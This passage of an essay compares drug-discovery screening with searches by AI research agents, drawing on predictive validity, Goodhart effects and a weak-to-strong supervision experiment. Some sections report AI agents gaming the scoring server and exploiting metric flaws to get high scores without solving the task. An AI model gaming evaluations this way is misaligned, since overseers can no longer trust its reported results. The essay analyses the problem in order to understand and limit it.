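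Screening against live bacteria, the obvious remedy, has also had poor results. Pfizer did so in some of its campaigns and got a success rate of 6.5%. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit, used live bacteria throughout. *48,015 → 0* (Rex and Bradford, 2024) describes how GARDP tested compounds from three Japanese companies on highly resistant strains of two Gram-negative species. Scientists had chosen 38,415 of the compounds using rules about which molecules can enter such bacteria and stay inside, but the screen produced no leads. Because the assay was realistic and the library reflected the best current knowledge, this failure counts against the chemists' rules as much as against testing in volume.

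GARDP at least learned early that its candidates weren't good enough. GSK's enzyme screens gave hits that looked worth pursuing, and the company discovered their weakness only after further chemistry.

### Libraries without antibiotics in them

An assay can find a good compound only if it is in the library. *Antibacterial Discovery*, a 2020 review, calls it a "fatal assumption" that company collections contained antibiotic-like material. Antibiotics are often larger and more complex than the molecules chemists make for other diseases. Shaw made the same point about combinatorial chemistry, where the needs of other fields had usually determined what the new libraries contained.

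The Community for Open Antimicrobial Drug Discovery screens compounds for outside researchers. Its *Institutional profile* reports that 0.21% of compounds from academic laboratories gave confirmed, non-toxic hits against Gram-negative bacteria, compared with 0.008% of 140,000 compounds from commercial "drug-like" libraries. A laboratory would have to screen about 26 times as many commercial compounds to get the same number of hits. That is a large effect for a change of library, but these are only hits, and academic chemists may simply make stranger molecules.

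Mass testing had worked very well for antibiotics before robots were used. Lewis (2013) points out in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* that nearly all antibiotics in use today date from the 1940s to the 1960s or derive from drugs of that period. Most came from screening soil bacteria called actinomycetes. This screening was also brute force, but researchers looked for extracts that stopped live bacteria from growing, and the extracts contained molecules that had evolved in microbes.

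That search eventually began to turn up the same compounds again. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* compares it to collecting coupons, where new ones come quickly at first but later draws are mostly duplicates. By 1958 companies were investing in ways to weed out rediscoveries. Screening a modern collection can also lead back to a known drug. GSK scientists tested about 1.7 million compounds, plus several thousand with known antibacterial activity, on live *Shigella*, which causes severe diarrhoea. The drug they put forward in *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* was an existing antibiotic.

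Screening has led to a small number of approved antibiotics. Rex and Bradford cite a review in which bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug, was the only antibiotic approved since 2000 that came from a screen. Zoliflodacin, which US regulators approved for gonorrhoea in December 2025, was developed from a compound that Pfizer scientists found by screening for activity against whole bacteria. GSK also won approval in March 2025 for gepotidacin, which acts on different targets from GSK's five leads. Drug Discovery News' *Gepotidacin could help fight antibiotic resistance on two fronts* describes it as the first oral antibiotic with a new mechanism for urinary infections in nearly 30 years.

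Other methods of finding antibiotics have also done badly. Companies used crystal structures to design antibiotics and got no clinical candidate. Halicin, a compound that an AI model picked out in 2020, killed many kinds of bacteria in the laboratory but lacked other properties that a drug needs. Antibacterial discovery is hard for everyone, so we can't conclude from the screening campaigns that chemists working from their own ideas would have done better.

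### Where approved drugs and candidates came from

Outside antibacterials, a respectable share of successful drugs came from screening. Tomé and colleagues report that of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 whose starting lead was known, 19 (33%) started from a high-throughput screening hit. Assuming 20 to 30 approvals a year, those 58 are only 11% to 16% of all new drugs in that period, and drugs with a well-documented origin may not be typical.

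Two later studies traced the origins of clinical candidates, compounds that companies thought good enough to test in people. *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From?* (Brown and Boström, 2018) covered 66 candidates described in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*. It attributed 29% to random high-throughput screening and 43% to compounds that were already known. *An Analysis of Successful Hit-to-Clinical Candidate Pairs* (Brown, 2023) repeated the exercise with 156 candidates published in the same journal from 2018 to 2021, and attributed 21% to random screening and 59% to known compounds.

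Part of the difference may be chance. With samples this small, a gap of eight percentage points is only about 1.2 standard errors. The 33% figure also comes from an earlier period and counts only drugs that had passed every trial, whereas most clinical candidates fail. As companies publish more compounds for a given target, their competitors have less need to screen for a starting point.

The category of known compounds also hides some of screening's influence. If one company finds a molecule by screening and publishes it, and a second company modifies it, the second company's candidate counts as coming from a known compound. The shares for HTS therefore probably understate how many drugs trace back to a screen. But a drug also counts fully toward screening even when chemists took years to develop it from a weak hit. Brown and Boström found that more than half of the candidates they studied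 had a very different structure from their starting point.

None of these counts gives a success rate. If 33% of companies' drugs came from screening, screening would look poor if 80% of their projects had begun with a screen, and excellent if 15% had. Pfizer's screens supplied the starting material for about 40% of its discovery projects in 1992. If that was typical, screening did about as well as the alternatives, or slightly worse, but one company in one year is weak evidence.

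### A hepatitis C drug with an unlikely target

Hepatitis C is a virus that damages the liver, and for years researchers could not grow it reliably in the laboratory. In 1999 a German group made the replicon, a shortened piece of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside human liver cells. The replicon produced no infectious virus, but researchers could use it to measure whether a compound stopped the copying.

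Most companies focused on two viral enzymes, a protease and a polymerase, whose functions they understood and could measure in a test tube. Bristol-Myers Squibb also screened about a million compounds against the replicon. Each well mixed cells carrying the hepatitis C replicon with cells carrying a replicon from a related cattle virus, and the assay took separate readings for each virus and for cell health. A compound that poisoned the cells or interfered with copying in general would affect more than one reading, so the first test already included a counter-screen.

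The team excluded hits that blocked the known enzymes. To find out how one of the remaining compounds worked, they grew replicons in its presence until resistant ones appeared, then looked for the mutations behind the resistance. These were in NS5A, a viral protein with no known enzyme activity. Few chemists would have chosen it as a target, and an ordinary enzyme assay would have had no activity to measure.

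The hit still needed a lot of work. Chemists found that a related compound was changing in the culture medium, and that much of its effect came from a larger molecule formed when two copies joined. This led them to design symmetrical molecules and eventually daclatasvir, which blocks the replicon at picomolar concentrations. Gao and colleagues reported in *Chemical genetics strategy identifies an HCV NS5A inhibitor with a potent clinical effect* (2010) that a single 100-milligram dose cut the amount of virus in patients' blood by a factor of about 2,000 within a day.

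Daclatasvir reached the market in 2014. In a trial that combined it with sofosbuvir, a polymerase inhibitor, 98% of patients with the most common type of the virus were free of it 12 weeks after treatment. Sofosbuvir came from a more traditional programme, in which chemists modified the building blocks that the polymerase uses. The cure therefore came from both methods, but only the screen could have led to NS5A at a time when nobody had a good reason to target it.

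### A cystic fibrosis drug and its odd assay

Cystic fibrosis results from faults in a single gene, which codes for a channel that lets chloride out of cells. Without enough working channels, thick mucus builds up in the lungs. The most common mutation, F508del, keeps most of the protein from reaching the cell surface. Another, G551D, lets the channel reach the surface but keeps it shut most of the time.

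Vertex, with funding from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, looked for compounds that would hold the channel open. *Rescue of CF airway epithelial cell function in vitro by a CFTR potentiator, VX-770* (Van Goor et al., 2009) describes the search. The researchers screened 228,000 compounds on mouse cells that carried the human F508del channel, using a dye that responds to the voltage change when chloride flows. They kept the cells cool beforehand because more of the faulty protein reaches the cell surface at low temperatures.

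After chemists had improved the best hits, the team tested them on lung airway cells from people with cystic fibrosis. In cells with one copy of G551D and one of F508del, the compound that became ivacaftor raised chloride transport about tenfold, to roughly half the normal level. In a later trial in patients with G551D, lung function after 24 weeks had improved by 10.6 percentage points more with ivacaftor than with placebo, measured as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person. The US approved the drug in January 2012.

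Ivacaftor alone did little for patients with two copies of F508del, even though the screen had used cells with that mutation. Cooling the cells had brought the channel to the surface in the assay, but in patients it still didn't get there. Vertex needed further compounds to move the protein to the surface, and it found the first in another cell-based screen. The assay identified a real effect on the channel, but predicting who would benefit required tests on patients' own cells and some understanding of the two mutations.

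### What these assays had that the antibacterial ones lacked

In both successful screens, a compound had to work in a living cell. The replicon screen rejected anything that couldn't enter a human cell or that damaged it. GSK's enzyme assays tested neither entry into bacteria nor toxicity, and entry proved to be the main obstacle. The screens differed less in how well their targets were linked to disease. Genetic studies had established that defects in the chloride channel cause cystic fibrosis, and GSK had shown that its targets were essential to bacteria.

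The follow-up tests also measured the disease unusually directly. Vertex could measure chloride transport both in the screen and in airway cells from patients, and Bristol-Myers Squibb could measure the virus in patients' blood within hours of a dose, so a mistake at the first stage would have shown up quickly.

But GARDP's assay used living cells too, so the library must also matter. Drug companies had built their collections mainly to act on human proteins and get into human cells, so they suited searches for drugs against a virus that copies itself in liver cells, or for drugs that act on a human chloride channel, better than searches for drugs against bacteria. A mass search seems to need an assay that includes the main obstacles and a library with at least a few candidates that can overcome them. In automated alignment research, methods should therefore have to work under the conditions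 of real use while agents are still choosing among them, wherever a developer can arrange that.

### How much of the blame belongs to screening

Stricter regulation and competition from older drugs raise the cost of every new drug, regardless of how chemists found it. Scannell notes that generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today, often at around a tenth of the original price. A new blood-pressure drug could be as good as any from the 1970s and still not be worth developing. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which laboratory models are poor. This shift would have lowered output per dollar even if screening had worked perfectly.

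These pressures do little to explain why the antibacterial campaigns failed. Much of the blame belongs to the enzyme assays and the compound libraries, along with the bacteria's defences. Cheap generics may have discouraged companies from investing in antibiotics, but they don't affect whether a compound can enter a bacterium, and most of GSK's projects ended before any regulator became involved. The targets were not obviously wrong either, since Vallance's slides describe plenty of good ones.

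It is harder to say how much screening is to blame for poor targets. When a drug hits its intended protein and patients don't improve, the screen worked as intended, and a chemist designing a molecule for that protein would have failed too. But Scannell argues that industrial screening helped make single proteins the standard target, because they are convenient to test in bulk. Early target-based projects also optimised for potency first, and produced compounds with other faults that chemists couldn't fix later.

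He contrasts this with James Black's work on stomach acid. According to a chemist on that project, the team did some of its optimisation in live animals, where it could measure acid production, the drug's movement through the body and side effects at the same time. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but the team learned much more from it. Scannell and Bosley formalise this trade-off between test quality and the number of candidates. If they are right, the most serious criticism of screening is that it drew money and attention away from better tests.

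Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the matter, in which chemists and a screen work on the same target with the same budget and are judged by success in patients. The closest is a comparison by Doman and colleagues (2002), *Molecular Docking and High-Throughput Screening for Novel Inhibitors of Protein Tyrosine Phosphatase-1B*, between a screen and a computer's choices for an enzyme involved in diabetes. The screen tested about 400,000 compounds and found 85 that blocked the enzyme, or 0.021%. A program that predicts how well molecules fit a protein's structure ranked about 235,000 others. The team tested 365 of the high scorers, and 127 blocked the enzyme, or 35%.

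Choosing compounds in advance thus gave a hit rate more than 1,600 times as high, and the best hit was somewhat more potent. But the two libraries differed, and the threshold for a hit was lenient enough to include compounds that merely clump together. Neither set of hits led to an approved drug.

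## Why a slightly better test can beat a hundred times more tests

Anyone who runs a large search has to decide how much accuracy to give up to run more tests, as drug companies did when they replaced slow animal tests with fast enzyme assays. Scannell and Bosley modelled this trade-off mathematically and found that small differences in accuracy often matter more than large differences in the number of tests.

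In the model, every candidate has a true value, R, and a score, Y. For a drug, R might be how well it would work in patients and Y how strongly it blocks an enzyme. The correlation between Y and R across all candidates, written ρ (rho), is the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates perfectly if ρ is 1, while choosing by score is no better than choosing at random if ρ is 0.

### Accuracy against volume

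Scannell and Bosley assume that Y and R follow a joint normal distribution, so that each has a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers pursue the candidates that score above a threshold yt, and a candidate counts as good if its true value is above a threshold rt. The PPV, the share of pursued candidates that are good, is then:

PPV = P(Y ≥ yt and R ≥ rt) / P(Y ≥ yt)

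Volume raises the PPV because it lets researchers set a stricter threshold. A laboratory that wants ten compounds to work on has to accept the top 1 in 10,000 if it tests 100,000 compounds, but it can insist on the top 1 in 1,000,000 if it tests 10 million. The formula gives these values when 1% of all candidates are good:

| ρ | PPV for the top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in 1,000,000 |
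|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

At ρ = 0.3, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the PPV from 12% to 19%. Increasing ρ to 0.4 without any extra testing raises it to 21%. The hundredfold increase in testing adds less than one percentage point at ρ = 0.1 and 27 points at ρ = 0.6.

Scannell and Bosley worked through many more combinations, for searches in which 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 candidates was good. Over much of the range, increasing ρ by 0.1 raised the PPV more than a tenfold increase in testing did. More testing helped most when successes were very rare and the test was already accurate.

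Differences of this size in ρ are hard to detect. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues point out in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that it would take hundreds of candidates to tell a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Drug companies can't get a representative sample, because they give patients only the compounds that passed earlier tests and never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Throughput and cost per test are much easier to measure and report. Yet Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the combined ρ of all the work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters trials.

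Their historical example is antibacterial research. Around 1930, chemists tested a few hundred compounds in live animals and had more success than companies that screened about 10 million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The comparison favors the older method, since nobody had yet made the easy discoveries when the chemists of 1930 were working. But if volume were a good substitute for accuracy, testing more than 10,000 times as many compounds should have helped more than it did.

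Scannell and Bosley also suspect that the average test in use has become worse. Good laboratory models of disease, such as those of stomach acid secretion, lead to good drugs, and researchers then have little reason to keep using the models. They go on using poor models, such as cancer cell lines, because the diseases remain uncured. A few such cases don't establish a general decline, however.

Several weak tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good test. Scannell and Bosley considered series of tests in which a candidate had to score in the top tenth on every test to pass, and they counted a candidate as good if its true value was in the top tenth. They assumed that the tests correlated with each other as strongly as each did with true value. With one test at a correlation of 0.9, researchers would screen 14 candidates for each good one they found, compared with 33 for two tests at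 0.7 and 70 for three tests at 0.6. A perfect test would require screening ten candidates, so the single test finds about 71% of the good candidates and the series of three finds about 14%. The single test also has the highest positive predictive value, meaning that the candidates that pass it are the most likely to be good.

### The best of many attempts

An AI agent that tries many training methods and keeps the top scorer is running a simpler kind of search. In the normal model, a candidate's true value is

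R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) · e

where e is random, independent of Y and zero on average. A candidate with score Y therefore has an expected true value of ρY. If an agent makes N independent attempts, the expected true value of the winner is ρ times the expected top score, which is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables.

| Attempts | Expected top score | Expected true value at ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.6 |
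|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

A thousand attempts at ρ = 0.3 give a result 0.97 standard deviations above the average candidate, and ten attempts at ρ = 0.6 give 0.92. Doubling ρ therefore almost makes up for running one hundredth as many experiments.

This happens because the top score rises very slowly as attempts increase. Doubling the expected top score from ten attempts takes about 570 attempts, but doubling ρ doubles the winner's expected true value for any number of attempts. The benefit of raising ρ by 0.1 depends on the starting point. With 100 attempts and a ρ of 0.5, it has the same effect as making four to five times as many attempts. With 10,000 attempts and a ρ of 0.3, it has the same effect as making about 400 times as many, because 0.1 is then a larger proportional improvement and extra attempts add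 less.

The calculation also shows that an agent would report a larger gain than it achieved. At ρ = 0.3, the best score from 1,000 attempts is more than three standard deviations above average, but the expected true value of that attempt is less than one standard deviation above average.

### Research taste on the same scale

Scannell and Bosley define a score broadly enough to include the "gut feelings" of an expert medicinal chemist and the ranking of projects from a company's portfolio meeting. Each has its own ρ. By this definition, research taste is another test, which is quick and needs no experiment but may not be very accurate.

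Suppose a researcher's taste has a ρ of 0.3 and an experiment has a ρ of 0.6. According to the table, choosing the most promising of 1,000 ideas on paper is then about as good as running experiments on ten random ideas and keeping the best.

Combining taste with experiments is better. If the researcher ranks 100 ideas by taste and tests only the top ten, the winner has an expected true value of about 1.4, assuming errors of taste are unrelated to experimental errors. Without taste, matching that would take about 60 experiments, and testing all 100 ideas would give 1.5. Fairly weak taste therefore saves about five experiments in six. That saving is small if an experiment costs a few dollars, but large if each one requires training a big model.

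Researchers can also use judgement to choose the test. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often have a sense of which disease models are valid, but give it too little weight compared with cost, throughput and fashion. They advise scientists to trust that sense more, even if it means screening a tenth as many candidates. But Scannell and colleagues warn that a biased or careless committee may have a much lower ρ than its evidence would allow.

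### Why a second test needs different errors

The gain from adding a test depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. If two tests each have validity ρ and correlate with each other at c, the validity of their average is

ρ × √(2 / (1 + c))

If two tests each have a validity (ρ) of 0.5 and their errors are independent, they correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and their average has a validity of 0.63. If they correlate at 0.9 instead, their average has a validity of 0.51, so the second test adds almost nothing. Two safety benchmarks that use the same AI model as a grader could easily correlate this highly.

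Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test may even lower the PPV if that test correlates strongly with the first but weakly with the outcome. In that case, a candidate that does well on both tests most likely does so because of an error the tests share, so the second threshold favours candidates that the first test wrongly passed. Agreement between two tests is therefore poor evidence that either is valid.

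Tests with independent errors also have a drawback, because few candidates do well on all of them and researchers have to screen more to find each success. In *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says he came to appreciate the value of such tests through data on compounds for nerve damage. A neuroscientist had tested the compounds over 25 years in macaques, rats, mice and pigs, against injuries that ranged from crushed spines to normal ageing. Scannell expected each model to predict human results poorly, but for different reasons, which he calls "uncorrelated wrongness". He found the results convincing enough to co-found a company to develop the compounds, so he has a stake in the argument.

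### When errors have heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, extreme errors are very rare, which favours large searches. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often got similar results. But with some kinds of error, a larger search brings no benefit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of a candidate's true value and an independent error. As the score threshold rises without limit, what happens to the expected true value of the accepted candidates depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

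If the errors' tails are light enough (roughly, shrinking faster than any exponential curve), the expected true value rises without limit, as long as true values have no upper limit. If the errors have heavy tails, which shrink more slowly than any exponential curve, and the true values have much lighter ones, the expected true value falls back to the average of all candidates, so the search does no better than a random choice. A very high score can come from a high true value, a large error or some of each. The most likely route includes a high true value when errors are light-tailed, but one enormous error is much more likely when they are heavy-tailed.

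Rare methods that exploit the metric can have a similar effect. Suppose that one training method in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the metric and gets the top score, although its true value is only average. All other methods follow the normal model with ρ = 0.6. The winner of ten attempts has an expected true value of 0.91, and the winner of 100 has 1.36. With 1,000 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one exploits the flaw, and the winner's expected true value falls to 0.72. With 10,000 attempts, it falls almost to zero, so a very large search does worse than a small one.

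AI developers had run into this problem in practice. They often train language models to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's ratings how to score answers. According to Kwa and colleagues, Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that performance on the true goal begins to fall if this training moves the language model too far from its starting point.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails. Two open models scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the distributions mostly looked normal. A search for texts with extreme scores found only small gains. This suggests the two models' errors have light tails, although Kwa and colleagues didn't measure the errors themselves. They doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and warn that future reward models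 could have heavy-tailed errors.

They note that a score with an upper limit prevents the extreme version of the problem. Many alignment metrics, such as accuracy, have such a limit. But if a method can reach the limit by exploiting a flaw while legitimate methods score below it, a large enough search will still tend to select the exploit.

### What happened when chemical libraries grew

Virtual drug screening offers a practical check on these ideas. Docking programs, which predict how well a molecule fits a protein, can now score billions of molecules that nobody has made. Chemists then make and test a small number of those that scored well.

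Larger libraries have given better hits so far. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares searches of 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules for compounds that block AmpC, a form of the bacterial enzyme β-lactamase. The share of tested molecules that worked doubled with the larger library, and the hits were more potent. The researchers also found fifty times as many inhibitors, but mostly because they tested 1,521 molecules instead of 44. The comparison of hit rates is also rough, because hit rates in the larger screen stabilized only after several hundred tests.

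*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* describes a similar improvement when chemists moved from a library of 7 million molecules to one of 2.6 billion. The larger library gave more potent compounds, including some that changed the receptor's activity at low concentrations, which none from the smaller library did. But the chemists had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

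As the libraries grew, they also took in more molecules that the program wrongly scored well. Suppose the program's mistakes give one molecule in 100,000 a falsely excellent score. A library of a million molecules contains ten of these false hits, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If chemists can make only the 100 top scorers, false hits would take up ten of the places with the smaller library and could take up all of them with the larger one. Something close to this happened in a search of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, where the program had modelled more than 98 of the top 100 in the wrong chemical form.

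Chemists have had some success catching such molecules with a second scoring method. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes a trial on 128 previously untested molecules with very high docking scores against AmpC. The second method, which handles the effect of water differently, flagged 39 as probable false positives. The researchers made and tested all 128. None of the 39 detectably blocked the enzyme, while 51 of the other 89 did. Excluding the 39 raises the hit rate from 40% to 57%.

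The filter did make mistakes on earlier data, wrongly flagging one potent compound for each of three targets out of nine, according to *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug discovery blog Practical Fragments. A calculation that needed more computing power did worse than the filter on the AmpC molecules, where it caught at most 24 of the 39 cheats and flagged nine compounds that worked. Another computationally intensive method caught 37 and flagged none that worked. Extra computing power evidently doesn't guarantee that a second test will expose the errors of the first.

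*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with measured potency for 202 molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein. Docking scores correlated with potency at about 0.23, and predictions from an AI model called Boltz-2 correlated at 0.6. But docking is about 10,000 times as fast, so it could score 100,000 molecules in the time Boltz-2 takes to score ten. By the best-of-N formula, the top molecule would then have an expected true value of 0.99 with docking and 0.92 with Boltz-2. A weak test can therefore match a much better one if it is fast enough.

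This comparison is only a rough guide, because the correlations come from a small set of fairly similar molecules and varied between targets. Among molecules known to bind, Boltz-2's correlation with potency was 0.49 for the sigma-2 receptor and 0.28 for a dopamine receptor, where docking's was 0.25. A test's predictive validity depends on the problem it is applied to, so a benchmark that predicts real behaviour well for one alignment failure may predict it poorly for another.

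Researchers can sometimes also search the larger libraries without docking every molecule. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a program that uses chemical similarity to choose which molecules to dock next. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, it found half of the top-scoring ones after docking 0.03% of the library, and 80% after docking 0.15%. Laboratory hit rates were substantially higher when the researchers stopped the search early, perhaps because the program reaches large families of related molecules first and these contain better compounds.

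### A nearly perfect checker

Mathematics is close to the opposite extreme from drug discovery, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Almost no false proofs pass this check, so the PPV stays near 100% even if successes are very rare.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. In drug discovery, the cost of telling the 9% from the rest could make such a search unattractive. In mathematics, nobody had to predict which problems the model could make progress on, and the failed attempts used little more than computing time.

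The checking wasn't fully automatic. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error. A proof checker also verifies only that a proof establishes a given statement, not whether the statement captures the question mathematicians care about or whether that question was worth asking.

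### Quality plus quantity

Scannell sees both possibilities in the use of AI for drug discovery. He thinks some of the first companies to combine biology with computing repeated the industry's old mistake of choosing assays that produced data easily over assays that resembled human disease. He says that giving an AI system data from poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate ...".

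He attributes much of the problem to incentives. A company that pays for a better disease model may gain little from it, because competitors can copy its drug target as soon as it publishes early trial results. Scientists who admit that their models are poor risk losing their programmes. Academics gain more from an exciting false result than from a dull true one, and few build a career on careful work to find out whether a mouse model predicts anything in people.

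Scannell thinks quality beats quantity, but that "the best thing is quality plus quantity". He is enthusiastic about companies that first develop an assay that captures the right biology and then use AI to get more out of it. The PPV table gives an idea of how much combining them could help. Starting from 12%, a hundred times more testing raises the PPV to 19%, doubling ρ to 0.6 raises it to 52%, and doing both raises it to 79%.

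## An experiment in which nine agents outscored two researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment dealt with weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves and, like the weaker model, would sometimes give wrong answers.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

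In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to study this problem with existing models. They trained a small model on correct answers for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. A large model has often learned most of what a task requires from its earlier training on text, so even imperfect labels may be enough to bring out that ability, though the model could also learn to copy the mistakes.

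They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. Its PGR would be 0 if it only matched the teacher, and negative if it did worse. Each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 here, but would change it by 0.2 if the gap were five points, so the score is noisier when the gap is small.

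Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks with GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2. They raised this to nearly 80% by encouraging the student to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much worse when the models had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, a task close to the one Anthropic later gave its agents.

Burns and colleagues also described two ways their setup may be easier than the real problem. Today's models have already seen human-level answers in their training text, whereas a future model may never have seen superhuman ones. A future model may also be very good at predicting what people would say, and so may copy its human teachers' mistakes more readily than today's strong models copy a weak model's. Either difference could cause a method with a high PGR to fail on superhuman models, and nobody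 knows how well PGR predicts success with them.

### The agents' task and tools

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen series, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The teacher did better than chance, the student had plenty of room to improve on it, and each training run took less than two hours.

They built three datasets, each with two possible answers per question. In the chat dataset, the model had to say which of two replies was better. In the mathematics and code datasets, it had to say whether a solution or a piece of code was correct. Each dataset had one test set that resembled the training data and one that differed from it. The second code test, for example, contained harder problems.

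Wen and colleagues put a lot of work into removing shortcuts. In the code dataset, they balanced correct and incorrect answers at every level of difficulty, so a model couldn't do well just by marking answers to hard problems as wrong. The agents still found ways to score well on mathematics and code without using the teacher's labels or the student's abilities. Wen and colleagues therefore had the agents optimise only for the chat dataset, where such tricks worked less well, and kept the other two for testing the resulting methods.

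The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, had code for the known methods and for training models. The correct answers were not on their machines, but the agents could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. According to Wen and colleagues, unlimited scoring encouraged gaming, and only a very strict limit, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours, prevented it.

The agents worked for five days, or 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97 on the chat dataset. Two of the study's researchers had earlier spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23.

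### How comparable the two efforts were

The two efforts probably cost about the same. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the full paper on the August experiment, reports that researchers were paid $150 an hour. At that rate, the 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing.

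But the researchers and the agents had different tasks. The researchers tuned four known methods to provide a baseline. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another on only the confident ones. A third relied on the strong model's own judgement, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the teacher. The agents started with code for these methods and were free to invent their own. The experiment shows that the agents' open-ended search beat a week of tuning known methods, but not what two researchers could have invented in that week.

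One of the agents' simpler methods suggests that the researchers could have done much better. It trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all the examples at a lower learning rate, so that the student keeps most of what it learned in the first stage. This method scored 0.68, but it differs only slightly from one the researchers had already tuned, and an experienced researcher could easily have thought of it.

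The score of 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents could check their scores without limit, so the test data became a validation set, used to choose a method rather than to test it independently. Agents could exploit this by re-running a method until it got a lucky score. But noise is unlikely to explain most of the 0.74 lead, especially as the method also did well on other data.

### How one of the methods works

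Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. One of these, EM posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and calculates how much to trust each one.

Before it is trained on the task, the strong model compares the two replies using several prompts, with the replies in both orders. Its answers give an initial probability that reply A is better, and their consistency shows how stable that estimate is.

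The agent's program then estimates how often the teacher mislabels different kinds of examples, based on features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. The agent has no correct answers to compare with, so its program looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most likely.

Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 30% chance of being better, but the teacher picks A. Suppose also that on examples like this the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better, and 40% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better is then:

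(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.43

The student therefore trains on a label that leans slightly towards B, although the teacher chose A. If the teacher were more reliable, picking A 90% of the time when A was better and 10% of the time when B was better, the probability would be 0.79 and the label would favour A.

Once the student has trained on these labels, its predictions should be better than the untrained model's. The program uses the new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's mistakes and correct the labels further, and it runs this cycle twice.

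### Results on other datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods from the chat dataset on mathematics and code. They adjusted settings for each dataset but left the methods unchanged. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics, but Anthropic reports that it made results on code worse. This method relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse for code.

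This is better evidence than the chat score, because the agents developed both methods on chat data and could not tune them to the other two test sets. It also shows that the two methods ranked highest by the agents' own score could differ greatly in how well they worked on other data.

The method was less successful in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the strong model gave A a 50% chance, the calculation would give 0.64, so the label would still favour A even though this teacher is often wrong.

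Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely, because they had it choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. Even so, the result on Sonnet 4 and the second method's failure on code had much the same cause. The untrained strong model's answers weren't useful enough. A researcher who understood the methods could easily check for this before trying them on a new model.

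Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method it tried on Sonnet 4. The announcement says it was the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But Wen and colleagues call it "one of" the top-performing ideas and identify it as EM posterior, which scored 0.78. Their account is more specific and probably correct. If so, the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97, which may never have been tested on a production model.

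### Decisions that people made

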